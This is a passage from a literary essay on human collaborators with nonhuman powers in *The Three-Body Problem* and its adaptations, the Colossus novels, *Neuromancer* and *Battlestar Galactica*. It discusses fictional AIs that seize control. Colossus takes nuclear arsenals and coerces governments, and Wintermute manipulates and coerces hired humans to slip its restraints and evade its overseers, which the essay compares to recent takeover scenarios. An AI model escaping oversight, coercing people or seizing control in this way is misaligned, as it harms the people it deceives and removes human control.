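The other unmaskings have worse consequences. Frederick Tyler, a former American Secretary of Defense, planned a fake defection to the Trisolaran fleet as cover for an attack. He kills himself after meeting his Wallbreaker. Manuel Rey Diaz, a former president of Venezuela, planned to threaten to crash Mercury into the sun, which would destroy the solar system along with the invaders. When people learn of the plan, a crowd in Caracas stones him to death.

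The Wallbreakers don't have to harm these men directly, because the plans are so alarming that revealing them is enough. A reader could even argue that Rey Diaz's Wallbreaker did humanity a service by exposing a plan that might have killed everyone. But Luo Ji, the fourth Wallfacer, eventually stops the invasion with a similar threat. He works out that civilizations in space destroy any others they can locate, and threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would also reveal Earth's.

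Luo Ji is the only person the Trisolarans ever order the ETO to kill. It tries three times and fails. The Trisolarans fear him because Ye Wenjie, the ETO commander who invited the invasion, had before her arrest explained to him the basics of how civilizations in space behave. Her explanation gives humanity its best idea for defending itself.

In return for this work, the Trisolarans give the ETO mostly information and orders. The Redemptionists probably consider contact with their Lord a reward. The Survivors have only the hope that their descendants will be safe.

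### The Earth Security Force

The trilogy's largest group of defectors appears in the third novel, *Death's End*, after Luo Ji's threat has kept the peace for about sixty years. In 2270 he hands the broadcast switch to his elected successor, an engineer named Cheng Xin. The Trisolarans attack within minutes. She can't bring herself to doom both worlds, so she discards the switch. Many Chinese readers despise her for it, but she isn't a defector, because she doesn't help the Trisolarans or want what follows.

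SuperSummary's *Death's End*, a guide to the novel, describes what the Trisolarans do after their victory. Their spokesman on Earth is an android called Sophon, which used to receive guests with an elaborate tea ceremony and now carries a sword. Sophon announces that a second, faster fleet will arrive in four years and that humanity must move to Australia and Mars. It says the Trisolarans will not exterminate anyone, out of respect for human civilization, and will later help people settle elsewhere in the solar system. People move only after a Trisolaran probe attacks cities on three continents.

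Several billion people crowd into Australia. Food runs short, refugees storm the cities, and the Australian government massacres them. Sophon sets a one-year deadline, after which it will have any human outside the permitted area hunted down. For this it creates the Earth Security Force, which SuperSummary calls "a human brigade of the Trisolaran army". Far more people apply than the force can take.

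People who police the evacuated continents for the Trisolarans do not have to live in the camp and can expect to eat. With the war lost and their families hungry, applicants have an obvious reason to join, whatever they think of humanity or the Trisolarans.

At the deadline, it becomes clear what they have agreed to. The Trisolarans want only a small fraction of humanity left when they land. The force kills people who stayed behind in distant cities and bombs every source of electricity in Australia, where so many people cannot feed themselves without it. Sophon then announces on television that the fleet will arrive in three months and suggests that the people in Australia eat one another.

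An early recruit might have believed he was joining a harsh but orderly relocation. Sophon had promised there would be no extermination, and people would have to move whether or not he enlisted. At that stage he resembles a deceived helper. But anyone who bombs the power stations can see what will happen to the people who depend on them, and if he carries on, he is a defector by any reasonable standard.

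His motive is harder to classify. He seeks the bargain, which suggests money in Burkett's broad sense, but his alternative is a starving camp, which suggests coercion. At least a few people can refuse. After the bombing, a member of the force finds Cheng Xin and hands her a telephone with Sophon on the line. Sophon offers to save her, but Cheng Xin declines and bargains instead for the lives of her assistant and an old man who took them in.

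The internment ends suddenly when a human warship far out in space, which the Trisolarans had failed to destroy, broadcasts the location of Trisolaris. Its crew knows that this exposes the solar system as well. The invading fleet turns away, and people in Australia learn that they can go home. That same morning, the members of the Earth Security Force lose their employer, who was also their only protector, and their victims become free to look for them.

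### Does betrayal still belong to the educated?

The worldwide rush to join the Earth Security Force seriously weakens the first novel's claim that only educated people could betray their whole species. If more people volunteer than there are jobs, the number of jobs limits the number of collaborators.

An ETO member has to think about humanity as a whole and decide against it, while a recruit to the Earth Security Force only has to think about feeding himself. He may be as loyal to his species as ever, and police it anyway because his children are among the people he hopes to keep alive. In the terms historians use for occupied Europe, he is a collaborator, and the ETO's believers are collaborationists. The claim may therefore hold in a narrower form, that only people with unusual educations become collaborationists against their own species.

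Timing explains the pattern at least as well as education does. Before the invasion, helping the Trisolarans meant years of secret work, a good chance of prison, and no benefit within a normal lifetime. Hardly anyone would accept those terms without a strong belief, and people with elaborate beliefs about the fate of civilization are often highly educated. After the defeat, helping them brought immediate safety, and refusing meant hunger. These incentives would produce a few ideologues first and a crowd later even if education had no effect on loyalty. They also give a simple reason why the ETO failed to recruit ordinary people, which is that it offered them a philosophy at a time when collaborating brought no practical benefit, such as a way out of a camp.

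The comparison between the two books is imperfect, because the crowd in *Death's End* grew up very differently from the villagers and workers of the first novel. SuperSummary describes decades of peace in which Trisolarans taught humans science and took up human art, and Cheng Xin is shocked by how much they contribute to human culture. People raised on Trisolaran films may well feel less instinctive loyalty to humanity. The novel gives no reason to think that the recruits are uneducated. It shows that betrayal can spread far beyond an elite, but not that the elite behaves better once the camps open.

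### The Tencent series

The Chinese company Tencent adapted the first novel as *Three-Body* (2023), a thirty-episode Mandarin series that changes the defectors very little. Ye Wenjie is still the commander, and Evans still controls the ship and the messages. The series also keeps the split between Adventists and Redemptionists, the characters Pan Han and Shen Yufei, and the religious language, including the chant about human tyranny. Its length lets viewers learn about the organisation as slowly as the police do.

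The main change is to Ye's past. The series starts with the police investigation, as the Chinese edition of the book does, and later keeps the killing of her father during the Cultural Revolution largely off screen. Viewers can gather that he died and that she suffered for being his daughter. But Liu wrote the scene to show an educated crowd and a frightened family letting it happen, and without seeing this, viewers have to take Ye's conclusion about human nature more on trust. The series relies more on the felled forests, the reporter who lets her take the blame for his letter, and the winter cell to explain her conclusion.

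### The Netflix series

Netflix's *3 Body Problem* (2024), by David Benioff, D. B. Weiss and Alexander Woo, instead opens with a long depiction of the struggle session, the public denunciation at which the Red Guards beat Ye's father to death. Derek Tsang, who directed the first two episodes, has said he wanted the audience to sympathise with Ye and understand her motives.

The series also rearranges the events that lead to her reply. In the novel she answers the Trisolarans, here called San-Ti, before she has met Evans, and she confronts her father's unrepentant killers years afterwards. On Netflix she already knows Evans when the warning arrives, and she has just met one of the Red Guards, who refuses to repent. The meeting now helps explain her original decision to betray humanity, rather than why she stood by it as in Liu's novel. This makes her easier to follow, but her decision looks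 more like a reaction to one bad day than the end of a long argument. Tewksbury (2024) asks viewers about the same choice, "Would You Push the Button?", in *3 Body Problem Episode 2 Recap*, written for Netflix's own site.

Ye leads the group in this version too, while Evans speaks for it from his ship. She reveals herself at a secret meeting in the English countryside, just before British security forces raid it. This version drops the factions, so no member kills another over whether the aliens should destroy humanity or live beside it, and the members simply want the San-Ti to come.

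Religion plays a larger part in the Netflix version than in the novel. In the novel the most devout members are the Redemptionists, although LitCharts also finds a Judeo-Christian framework among the Adventists in the name of their ship, *Judgment Day*. On Netflix the whole group shares one faith, and Evans, who in the book cares mainly about birds and other animals, talks to the San-Ti as a believer talks to God. Families with children live on his ship, and the British kill all of them when they use nanofibres to slice it apart in the Panama Canal. The scientist who invented the fibres is so disgusted that she stops working on Earth's defence for a time. The scene makes it harder to see the defectors only as an enemy force.

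A new character, Tatiana Haas, does most of the group's killing. One of her victims is Jack Rooney, a businessman who plays the recruiting game, hears what the aliens want, and asks to leave. She murders him in his own house, and the San-Ti hide her from the detective watching outside and the eighteen cameras inside. This is a more direct favour than the information Liu's Trisolarans give their followers, and it probably strengthens her faith in them.

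The San-Ti do not return that devotion. Evans reads them the story of the wolf, as in *The Dark Forest*, and they conclude that they cannot live alongside people who lie. After Ye is captured, she says the San-Ti allowed it because they no longer need her. She hears a recording of their conversation with Evans, and soon the San-Ti use every screen on Earth to tell people that they are bugs.

Ye's last acts also differ. In the novel, she gives Luo Ji his clue while she still commands the ETO, and her intention is unclear. In the Netflix series, she waits until the San-Ti have discarded her, then gives the clue to the physicist Saul Durand as a joke that the San-Ti will struggle to decode. This makes it look like a deliberate attempt to undo some of the harm. She returns to Red Coast intending to kill herself, and Tatiana arrives with orders from the San-Ti to give her a painless death. The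 two women watch the sunset together. Tatiana continues to serve the San-Ti even after they order the death of the woman who founded her religion.

Although the series moves most of the story to Britain and makes most of its scientific heroes people there, Ye, the woman who betrays the Earth, is still Chinese. China Military Online, a publication of the Chinese armed forces, complained that the adaptation kept the Chinese villains and dropped the book's picture of a modern China. The complaint is partly fair, because the hero of Liu's novel, Wang Miao, and its detective are also Chinese and balance Ye. However, the series does make Tatiana and Evans just as guilty as she is.

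Netflix will release the six-episode second season of *3 Body Problem* on 14 January 2027. What's on Netflix's *3 Body Problem Season 2 Teaser & First Looks* lists Marlo Kelly, who plays Tatiana, among the returning regulars, and MEAWW's *‘3 Body Problem’ finally gets first Season 2 footage after 3-year delay* says her character is still devoted to the San-Ti. T3's *Netflix drops a massive sci-fi bombshell* predicts sabotage by humans who side with the aliens. Spry (2026), in *‘3 Body Problem’ season 2 gets a release date*, mentions "pro-alien factions", but this doesn't show that the Adventists and Redemptionists will return. These previews are based largely on a teaser less than two minutes long.

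The teaser also introduces a humanlike emissary from the San-Ti. Inverse's *3 Body Problem Season 2 Trailer* takes this emissary to be Sophon, the android who recruits the Earth Security Force in *Death's End*. What's on Netflix reports that fans noticed Australia at the centre of the Earth on the season's poster, but Netflix has not confirmed that the resettlement is part of the story.

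## Worshippers in the Colossus novels and a hired crew in Neuromancer

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), humans build the nonhuman power themselves and give it control of their nuclear weapons when they switch it on, whereas the Trisolarans must reach Earth before they can rule it. The scientist Charles Forbin has designed a computer to run the defences of the United States of North America. He has misgivings, but the president is eager to give up the responsibility. EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, a reference summary of the three books, recounts an exchange in which a colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists and Forbin replies that nonscientists should have to read it.

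Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and the two computers ask for a link. Their governments agree, but become alarmed at how fast the machines are exchanging ideas and cut the connection. Each computer then fires a missile at the other side's territory, and both refuse to shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but thousands of people still die, and the merged machine controls both arsenals.

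Hardly anyone in this first novel is a defector. People obey Colossus because it will destroy a city if they don't, so they fail the second condition, that they could have refused. Jack Fisher, a mathematician on the project, betrays it to the Soviet Union by spying, but this stops mattering once the two countries' computers become one. Forbin serves as the machine's spokesman under virtual house arrest. He persuades it that humans need regular sex, so that a colleague, Cleo Markham, can visit him and carry messages to people planning sabotage. When the saboteurs tamper with a warhead, Colossus detonates it in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a missile. Colossus predicts that Forbin will come "to respect and love me", and he answers, "Never!"

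### The Sect

*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) opens five years later, when many people do love Colossus. An improved Colossus on the Isle of Wight has ended war and poverty. It has also banned art, according to the publisher SF Gateway's description of the novel, and it experiments on people to learn about emotion. EBSCO describes one experiment in which it tests whether an artist will give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. A growing movement called the Sect worships Colossus as a god, enforces its commands and hunts for traitors. The penalty for working against the machine is beheading.

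People could easily take Colossus for a god, since it watches everybody, punishes disobedience and has delivered peace. The Sect's members live under its rule and can see the experiments as well as the prosperity, so they know far more about it than the Redemptionists in *The Three-Body Problem* know about their Lord.

In MICE terms, their motive is officially ideology. But showing devotion also helps protect them in a country full of secret police, and it may help their careers. Galin, one of the Sect's founders, was an administrator named Alex Grey before he changed his name. An outsider would struggle to tell which members believe what they recite, as with the careerists of occupied France.

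Worship alone doesn't make someone a defector. Colossus already rules, and someone who only prays to it does little to strengthen its hold on others. Its rule has also made many people safer and richer, which makes its followers hard to judge, as Stormgren is in *Childhood's End*. The members who hand over resisters are much easier to judge. They know that Colossus destroyed Los Angeles and what it does to the people it convicts. They could also stay out of the hunt, as Forbin does. He despises the cult and survives, though he is more useful to the machine than most people.

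Forbin is a different sort of collaborator from the Sect's believers, who are collaborationists. He has married Cleo, has a son, and works for Colossus as its Director of Staff. The Sect reveres him as "Father Forbin", the machine's apostle, which he finds contemptible. He began serving Colossus as a prisoner, and he stays because he no longer expects anything but its rule and has a family and an important job under it.

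### Help from Mars

Cleo belongs to the Fellowship, a secret group that wants to destroy Colossus. Its leader, Edward Blake, manages the information that goes into the machine. On a secluded beach, Cleo picks up a radio transmission from Mars. The senders already know that she is in the Fellowship, and they offer to help. They ask for a circuit diagram of one of Colossus's input terminals and a sample of the data it receives. In EBSCO's account, they say they are worried that Colossus might extend its rule to their planet.

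The Sect soon arrests Cleo. Colossus sentences her to three months on Tahiti, in an experiment modelled on the Roman legend of the rape of the Sabine women. Blake tells Forbin what the experiment involves, and Forbin, who has put up with the machine for five years, agrees to help destroy it. He travels in disguise to Newfoundland and then to Central Park in New York, where the Martians transmit a mathematical problem that he cannot understand. Blake feeds it to Colossus. The machine begins to make mistakes in its speech and breaks down before it can finish warning Forbin about a threat from space that it had been preparing to meet.

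Blake immediately tries to take Colossus's place by threatening the world's capitals with a fleet of automated battleships. Then two objects leave the orbit of Mars, and Forbin hears by radio that they are coming and that he must not restart Colossus.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) the visitors turn out to be the moons of Mars, which are alive. They want half of Earth's oxygen as a shield against radiation from the Crab Nebula. Taking it would kill about a quarter of humanity.

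The Martians make first contact, with Cleo, and don't mention an invasion, although Hachette Australia's description of *Colossus and the Crab* says that Forbin "called upon invaders from Mars", which makes him sound like Ye Wenjie at her transmitter. The Fellowship meets the first two conditions. The Martians are stronger than humanity, since they can break a machine that humanity could not, and nobody forces Cleo, Blake or Forbin to accept their help. On the third condition, its members resemble the people in "To Serve Man", because they don't know what the visitors want. Ye read a plain warning before she replied, whereas Colossus warns the Fellowship only as the machine fails, after the problem has taken effect.

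So they are deceived helpers, though careless ones. The Martians give a plausible reason for wanting Colossus gone, but no hint of how they would treat an Earth without it. The helpers should have asked more questions of beings who could find a secret resister on a beach and defeat the strongest machine on the planet with one problem. If Blake noticed this and chose not to think about it, he would count as a defector under the rule for people who avoid finding out. But he may only have been in a hurry, since he wanted to take Colossus's place.

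The definition is harder to apply to what they do next. Forbin has workers build the oxygen collector to Martian instructions, knowing what it is for, but he has little choice. The Martians have already punished Blake's defiance with a mental attack that leaves him badly weakened, and Forbin is stalling while the two secretly plan to reactivate the original Colossus in Colorado. Blake, who could have left it switched off, succeeds in reactivating it and so gives a nonhuman power its nuclear weapons back, knowing how it used them before.

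It would be perverse to call this a betrayal of humanity, because the likely alternative is that one person in four suffocates. The fourth condition should therefore compare the harm a helper can foresee with what would happen if he refused. Collaborators can abuse that comparison, since the Vichy government also said it was choosing the lesser evil. Blake's case is stronger because a brief trial of the collector has already devastated part of England.

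Once Colossus has the facts, it takes the Martians' side. It calculates that the sun will swell and swallow the Earth but not Mars, so humans will need Mars as a refuge. Forbin, out of contact, attacks and destroys the collector with an old-fashioned warship, and dies in the battle. Colossus and the Martians then agree to take the oxygen slowly enough to spare human life. EBSCO reports that Colossus will remain humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves. After rebelling, the Fellowship asks Colossus to take charge again, and it does.

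### The people who free Wintermute

Unlike Colossus, which has an arsenal and rules the planet, the AI Wintermute in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) has owners. It belongs to the company of a reclusive family, the Tessier-Ashpools, and physical restraints stop it from becoming more intelligent. One character explains, "Every AI ever built has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead." If Wintermute tries to get round its restraints, an international agency called the Turing Registry will wipe it.

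Wintermute wants to break the restraints and merge with a second Tessier-Ashpool AI, Neuromancer. It needs people to attack the family's computer defences with a virus and to speak a password at a terminal in the family's home, a villa in orbit. George Mason University's *Neuromancer Part 4*, a set of course notes, explains that Wintermute's design prevents it from knowing the password, even if a person told it. So it assembles a crew, and almost every member has a different reason for being there.

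Case, the hacker, is twenty-four and used to break into corporate systems by connecting his nerves to a computer network. Then he stole from his employers, and they crippled him with a nerve toxin. He has spent his money on clinics in Japan that couldn't cure him, killed three people over small sums in one month, and is more or less waiting for somebody to kill him. A man named Armitage tells Case that a computer model predicts he will die within a month, and offers to repair his nerves. Case says he doesn't believe the offer, and that if he did he would "ask what your terms were".

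After the operation, Case learns that the surgeons have fixed fifteen slowly dissolving sacs to the walls of his arteries. They contain the same toxin that his former employers used to damage his nervous system. Armitage will have the sacs neutralised if Case finishes the job. Otherwise, the toxin will damage his nervous system again and he will lose his ability to enter cyberspace.

This combines the M and the C in MICE. Armitage has Case's nerves repaired as advance payment and then threatens to undo the repair, so the more Case enjoys it, the more he has to lose. The threat doesn't have to be true. When Case asks whether the sacs really exist, Molly answers, "Maybe, maybe not. Works either way."

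Molly, the crew's fighter, works for pay and for her reputation. When Case asks what hold Armitage has over her, she says, "Professional pride, baby, that's all." She is also the first to investigate who is behind Armitage, because the spending makes no sense to her. She tells Case that they could have hired twenty first-rate hackers for what his surgery cost. Gibson doesn't explain why Wintermute preferred a ruined hacker, but perhaps it was because a healthy one could have walked away. Molly stays after she discovers that her employer is an AI.

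The same principle applies to the minor characters. Peter Riviera, who can project whatever he imagines as a hologram, is an addict, and Armitage has Molly ration his drugs. The dead hacker Dixie Flatline, who survives as a recording, asks only to be erased afterwards. Wintermute also uses religion where it helps. The founders of Zion, a Rastafarian settlement in orbit that lends the crew a ship, hear Wintermute as a prophetic voice, though they suspect it may be a false prophet.

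Armitage turns out to be Wintermute's creation. He was once Willis Corto, an American colonel who led a raid into Siberia. His superiors knew that Russian weapons would bring down his aircraft and sent him anyway, apparently to see what would happen. He came home blind, without legs and missing most of his jaw. A congressional aide offered to have his body repaired in return for rehearsed testimony. That testimony saved the careers of three officers who had hidden what they knew. Corto killed the aide, drifted through crime for years, became obsessed with betrayal and ended up catatonic in a French hospital. There he took part in an experiment that used computers to treat schizophrenia, and Wintermute built the Armitage personality on what was left of Corto's.

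Corto's grievance would make him an ideal recruit, but Wintermute doesn't recruit him. Instead it creates Armitage, a personality with no grievance and barely any inner life, and gives him orders in the guise of General Girling, who, according to George Mason University, was the commander who betrayed Corto's unit. Armitage fails the second condition for the same reason as Heinlein's slug-ridden hosts. When Corto's own mind begins to return, he launches himself from the ship in an escape pod, and Wintermute kills him by arranging for a hatch to be open.

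Marie-France Tessier-Ashpool is the closest thing to a believer in the novel, though she died before the story starts. Her husband and most of her children have themselves frozen and thawed at intervals to prolong their lives, a practice she considered a sham. According to George Mason University, she wanted the family to live in symbiosis with its AIs as a kind of hive mind, with little individual consciousness left. Near the end, Case concludes that she must have built into Wintermute the compulsion to free itself and merge.

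Her motive is ideological, but her plan was only for her own family. It isn't clear that she expected the rest of humanity to suffer, or that she thought about them at all. The result also differed from her plan. When Case asks the merged AI whether it is what she wanted, it says, "She couldn't imagine what I'd be like."

### "You have no care for your species"

Three agents of the Turing Registry arrest Case in his hotel room before the final break-in and charge him with conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence. He tells them, "I'm just hired help."

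Michèle, one of the agents, finds this worse than a confession. "You have no care for your species," she says. She tells him that people dreamed of pacts with demons for thousands of years, and that such pacts are possible only now. She asks what his price would be for helping "this thing to free itself and grow". Then she points a pistol at him and orders him to get dressed and come to Geneva to testify, or die now.

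Case says that he is already dressing. According to LitCharts' *chapter 13*, a study guide's page on the scene, he is unmoved because he sees Wintermute as nearly human and respects its power without fearing it, while Michèle sees a demon that must stay shackled. This reading may be too tidy, since Case is naked, ill from a drug he took the night before and looking at a gun, so his failure to argue is weak evidence of a considered view. Dixie has also told him that an AI "ain't no way human".

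Case's failure to mention the toxin sacs is more revealing. They would be a good answer to Michèle's question about his price and an excellent legal defence, and he thinks of them as he puts on his shirt. Instead he offers only an employee's excuse, that he doesn't know what the job is for. That isn't quite true, because he and Dixie have already worked out that the job is probably to cut the restraints on an AI's intelligence.

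Wintermute kills all three agents within minutes, using a small aircraft and a gardening robot. Case runs, shouting that Wintermute is crazy. Back at his computer, he suggests to Dixie that they give up and escape, though the sacs would then presumably destroy his nerves. Dixie asks whether he doesn't want to see what their new virus can do. Case hesitates, looks at the defences he has come to break, and goes ahead. The sacs forced him into the job, but he continues at least as much out of curiosity about the virus.

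Case gives his only general reason for helping Wintermute later, at the terminal. 3Jane, Marie-France's daughter, has the password and is mostly bored. Case shouts at her that if she withholds it, nothing will ever change for her. He admits he has "no idea at all what'll happen if Wintermute wins" but says "it'll change something", and she gives the password.

Michèle is right that Case doesn't care about his species, but it is less certain that he betrays it. He knows whom he is helping, and a freed AI that merges with the world's computer network is plausibly stronger than humanity. He could have stopped, though he would have suffered terribly for it. But he doesn't have good reason to expect mass death, subjection or replacement, because neither he nor the Turing agents know what Wintermute will do. He does have reason to be alarmed, since the crew's earlier burglary caused a riot that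 killed fourteen people and he has just watched the AI murder three police officers. He risks other people's lives without trying to find out how great the danger is, but he probably falls just short of the fourth condition.

As far as anyone can tell, the risk Case took does no harm, but that doesn't excuse him for taking it. The merged AI tells him, "Things aren't different. Things are things", and says it has found another of its kind in the Centauri system.

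### Believers and employees

Wintermute also pays its helpers, and treats them much more honestly than the Trisolarans treat the ETO. LitCharts notes that it transfers money to everyone who helped it, though it actually pays only those who are still alive and on its side. Case and Molly get large sums in Swiss accounts, Zion gets its fee, and the AI erases the crew's crimes from the Turing Registry's records. It has even made Case's brain produce the enzyme that loosens the toxin sacs. Case spends his share on a new pancreas and liver, a new computer and a ticket home, and goes back to work.

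The Sect's members police their neighbours without pay because they believe in Colossus, so the machine doesn't need separate leverage over each of them. The habit of obedience also outlasts the machine. After Colossus breaks down, Forbin holds the world government together by bluffing, which would be very hard if people had obeyed only for wages.

But people can only worship a power they know about, and they are more likely to worship one that has already won. If Wintermute had attracted a public following, the Turing Registry would have destroyed it, so it hires people who don't know who they are working for, as the AIs in some recent takeover scenarios do. It doesn't need their affection either, whereas Colossus wants Forbin to love it. During the last attack, Wintermute tells Case in a borrowed voice that he has to hate somebody: "Them, me, it doesn't matter." Hatred makes Case faster,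 and Wintermute doesn't mind being hated as long as he breaks through.

Employees have disadvantages too. Armitage has a mental breakdown just before the final assault, and Riviera deserts to 3Jane and helps her capture Molly. Payments can also be traced. Wintermute paid for Case's operation by giving the clinic the surgical technique. The clinic's owner then applied for seven patents on it and gained control of three medical research groups. A back-street surgeon's sudden wealth attracted attention, which led the Turing agents to Case. Michèle, one of the agents, says this was perhaps "Wintermute's first mistake".

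Colossus doesn't have to pay its worshippers, and they bring it down by accident. The Sect arrests Cleo, who has been plotting against the machine, but leaves Blake at the input terminals. It also gives Forbin, who has accepted everything else Colossus did, a reason to carry the Martians' problem home.

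## Gaius Baltar and the New Caprica police in Battlestar Galactica

The machines in *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series that ran from 2003 to 2009, have to govern people who hate them. They rule through a frightened human president, Gaius Baltar, and a masked human police force, though few of these collaborators want the machines to win. The machines can't count on worship, as Colossus can, or hire people who don't know who employs them, as Wintermute does.

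The Cylons are machines that humans built as slaves. They rebelled, fought a war, agreed to a truce and disappeared. Forty years later, they return with nuclear missiles and kill billions of people in a surprise attack. About fifty thousand survivors escape in a fleet of ships guarded by the warship *Galactica*. By this time, some Cylon models look human. Each of these models has many copies, and a copy that dies wakes in a new body with its memories.

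### A lover, a warhead and a surrender

Gaius Baltar is an eminent computer scientist. Before the Cylon attack, he is sleeping with a woman he believes works for a defence company. He gives her access to the secret defence mainframe to help her employers win contracts, and she helps him write a navigation program for the warships. She is a Cylon, a Number Six model, and she hides back doors in the program that let the Cylons disable the warships. On the day of the attack, she tells him she is a Cylon.

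Baltar's society punishes this kind of treason with death, but he thought he was betraying it to a company. He therefore does not meet the third condition, which requires him to know whom he is helping. This makes him a deceived helper, though a corrupt one. His main motive is to keep his lover, which none of the MICE categories covers.

Baltar's fear of discovery comes afterwards. Aboard *Galactica* he notices a Cylon device in the command centre, but he can't report it without explaining how he recognises it. He invents evidence against a civilian, Aaron Doral, who happens to be a Cylon. A vision of Six that only Baltar can see plays on his fear, and later persuades him to give a nuclear warhead to a movement that wants peace with the Cylons. He gives it to Gina, whom he knows to be another copy of Number Six.

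Baltar's gift of a warhead to Gina, a Cylon, is the strongest evidence that he is a defector. He chooses to arm her when only fifty thousand people are left, and he knows what the weapon can do. He is far behind in the presidential election until scouts find a planet, New Caprica, and he promises to colonise it. Gina sets off the warhead aboard a passenger liner on the day he becomes president. He settles most of the survivors on New Caprica, and a year later the Cylons, a light-year away, see the flash and follow it to the planet.

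When the Cylon fleet arrives, the remaining warships flee and Baltar surrenders. This time he knows whom he is dealing with, but he has almost no choice, because resistance would probably get everyone in the settlement killed. Ronald D. Moore, who developed the series, explains in the Chicago Tribune's *Ron Moore talks Season 3* (2006) that two Cylons who had fallen in love with humans had persuaded the other Cylons to try living beside humans. Surrender was defensible if we judge a helper by comparing the harm he can foresee with what would happen if he refused.

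His staying on as a figurehead is harder to defend. He tells the Cylons that the occupation can't work and that they should leave, but his presence lets them issue orders in the name of a human government, as real occupiers have done. Moore says in his commentary, transcribed in Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:Occupation*, that the writers discussed Vichy France, the West Bank, British soldiers in colonial American homes and Roman Gaul. He denies setting out to make a statement about Iraq, which American forces were occupying at the time, though he told the Chicago Tribune that some overtones were hard to avoid. In Moore's favourite scene from the opening episodes, Baltar visits his predecessor, Laura Roslin, in prison and challenges her over the resistance's suicide bombings. Moore thinks viewers are briefly unsure whose side they are on.

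After another bombing, the Cylons want Baltar to sign an order. According to the episode summary *Precipice*, it imposes death on anyone even suspected of helping the resistance. Baltar refuses, and a copy of Doral points a gun at him. Caprica-Six, the Cylon who once seduced Baltar and now loves him, tries to intervene, and Doral shoots her in the head. Unlike Baltar, she can expect to wake in a new body. Baltar then signs the order.

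The Cylons clearly coerce Baltar into signing. They already hold the prisoners, so his refusal might not have saved any of them. He could have died rather than give the Cylons a president's signature, and a braver man might have, but lacking that courage doesn't make him a defector.

Baltar never wants humanity to lose, but he signs an order to execute about two hundred people to save his own life. Ye Wenjie, in *The Three-Body Problem*, invites an invasion, though she had earlier almost frozen to death rather than sign a false report. Baltar shows that a highly educated person can betray humanity without a philosophy or a grievance. He acts out of vanity and fear, and each betrayal leads to others because it gives him more to hide.

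When the humans escape from New Caprica, Baltar leaves with the Cylons. He learns that nobody aboard their ship knows what five of the Cylon models look like, and begins to hope he is one of the five. He admits this is wishful thinking. If it were true, his crimes would no longer be betrayals, and he could be a hero to another people.

### What Jammer thought he was doing

Moore imagined the first weeks of the occupation, which the series skips, as a time when the Cylons made promises and handed out medicine. They also imposed a curfew. According to IMDb's summaries of *The Resistance*, a set of short online episodes that fill part of the gap, the first thing the Cylons built was a jail. Armed robots called Centurions did most of the policing until the Cylons set up a human force to take over.

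The Cylons forced some people into the New Caprica Police. According to Battlestar Wiki's *New Caprica Police*, others volunteered because they believed humans could handle the population better than Centurions and so prevent needless deaths. Members of the resistance think as many as two hundred people have joined, but they can't be sure because the police wear masks.

One recruit is James Lyman, a former deckhand known as Jammer. During an earlier Cylon attack on the ship, he hid in an arms locker, terrified, and then joined the fight, according to Battlestar Galactica Wiki, another fan encyclopedia. On New Caprica he starts out in the resistance and helps hide its weapons in a temple, where a massacre later takes place. The Cylons detain and question him. According to IMDb's *Webisode 9*, his old boss, Galen Tyrol, meets him on his release and asks what he told them.

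Jammer then sits in on a meeting where Saul Tigh, the resistance leader, plans an attack near a hospital and accepts that people there may die. According to Battlestar Wiki's *New Caprica Resistance*, growing doubts about Tigh's tactics lead Jammer to join the police. MICE describes him badly because his conviction is about protecting his own side. He does not share the Cylons' cause, which makes him a collaborator but not a collaborationist. Jammer thinks he can provide some safety for his neighbours, whereas recruits to the Earth Security Force in *Death's End* mostly want it for themselves and their families.

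A pilot named Tucker Clellan, grieving for his wife, joins the police as a double agent and blows himself up at a graduation ceremony, killing thirty-three new recruits. His target was Baltar, who had stayed away. The Cylons respond with mass arrests. According to *Precipice (Battlestar Galactica)*, an encyclopedia entry on the episode, Jammer leads the arrests, most of which happen at night. The police take Tyrol's wife, Cally, among others. Jammer asks a Cylon to have her released, but the Cylon says she can't help.

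He then goes with the group that takes Cally and about two hundred other prisoners to a firing squad of Centurions. He cuts her loose and tells her to run. The resistance ambushes the execution party and rescues the others.

Jammer's reasoning has some merit. Somebody was going to police New Caprica, and a Centurion would not have let Cally go. But he saves only one prisoner out of two hundred, and she is the wife of a friend. As a former member of the resistance, he also knows far better than a Centurion whom to arrest and where they sleep, so his help may have led to more deaths than he prevented. The series never shows that the police reduced the killing overall. He may have joined in good faith, but by the time he escorts prisoners to be shot, he knows what he is part of and meets all four conditions, even if he hates it.

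Quitting also becomes dangerous. According to The Federalist's *Revisiting Battlestar Galactica* (2018), Tyrol has warned Jammer that people who work with the Cylons will hang someday. That threat might keep a man from joining, but it gives one who has already joined a reason to fear liberation. Burkett's observation that people tend to stick to earlier commitments also applies. Jammer has told himself that he is saving lives, and if he resigned he would have to admit that he wasn't.

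### The Circle

After the escape, the former prisoners and resistance fighters judge the collaborators. Tom Zarek, who had been on his way to the firing squad, is president for a few days. He secretly authorises six people to try suspects and execute anyone they unanimously find guilty. The Federalist notes that the writers had many historical examples to draw on, including the retaliation in France after the Second World War.

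The six, who include Tyrol and Tigh, call themselves the Circle. Tigh lost an eye in a Cylon prison and has killed his wife, Ellen, because she gave the Cylons information to save his life. In the Los Angeles Times' *It's a tough universe* (2006), Moore summed up the resistance's rule as "you collaborate, you die".

Battlestar Wiki's episode guide *Collaborators* begins with Jammer, who begs Tyrol to believe that he freed Cally. Without checking his claim, the Circle puts him in one of *Galactica*'s launch tubes and opens it to space. Tyrol asks Cally how she escaped only after the execution, and she says she thinks one of "those goons" let her go. Her account might not have earned Jammer an acquittal even if the Circle had heard it first.

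Felix Gaeta worked in Baltar's office throughout the occupation and used the job to pass secrets to the resistance. He signalled each delivery by turning over a dog's bowl. His contacts did not know who he was, so his job made him look like a collaborator.

Four members vote to convict Gaeta. A fifth, Samuel Anders, says he is finished with killing and leaves. His wife, the pilot Kara Thrace, replaces him. She is still furious about her months as a captive. Gaeta has already told her about the bowl, which meant nothing to her. She votes guilty, and Tyrol, the last holdout, gives in. In the launch tube Gaeta refuses to beg, and Thrace mocks his story about the bowl. Tyrol, hearing it for the first time, realises that only the informant could have known the signal and unties Gaeta.

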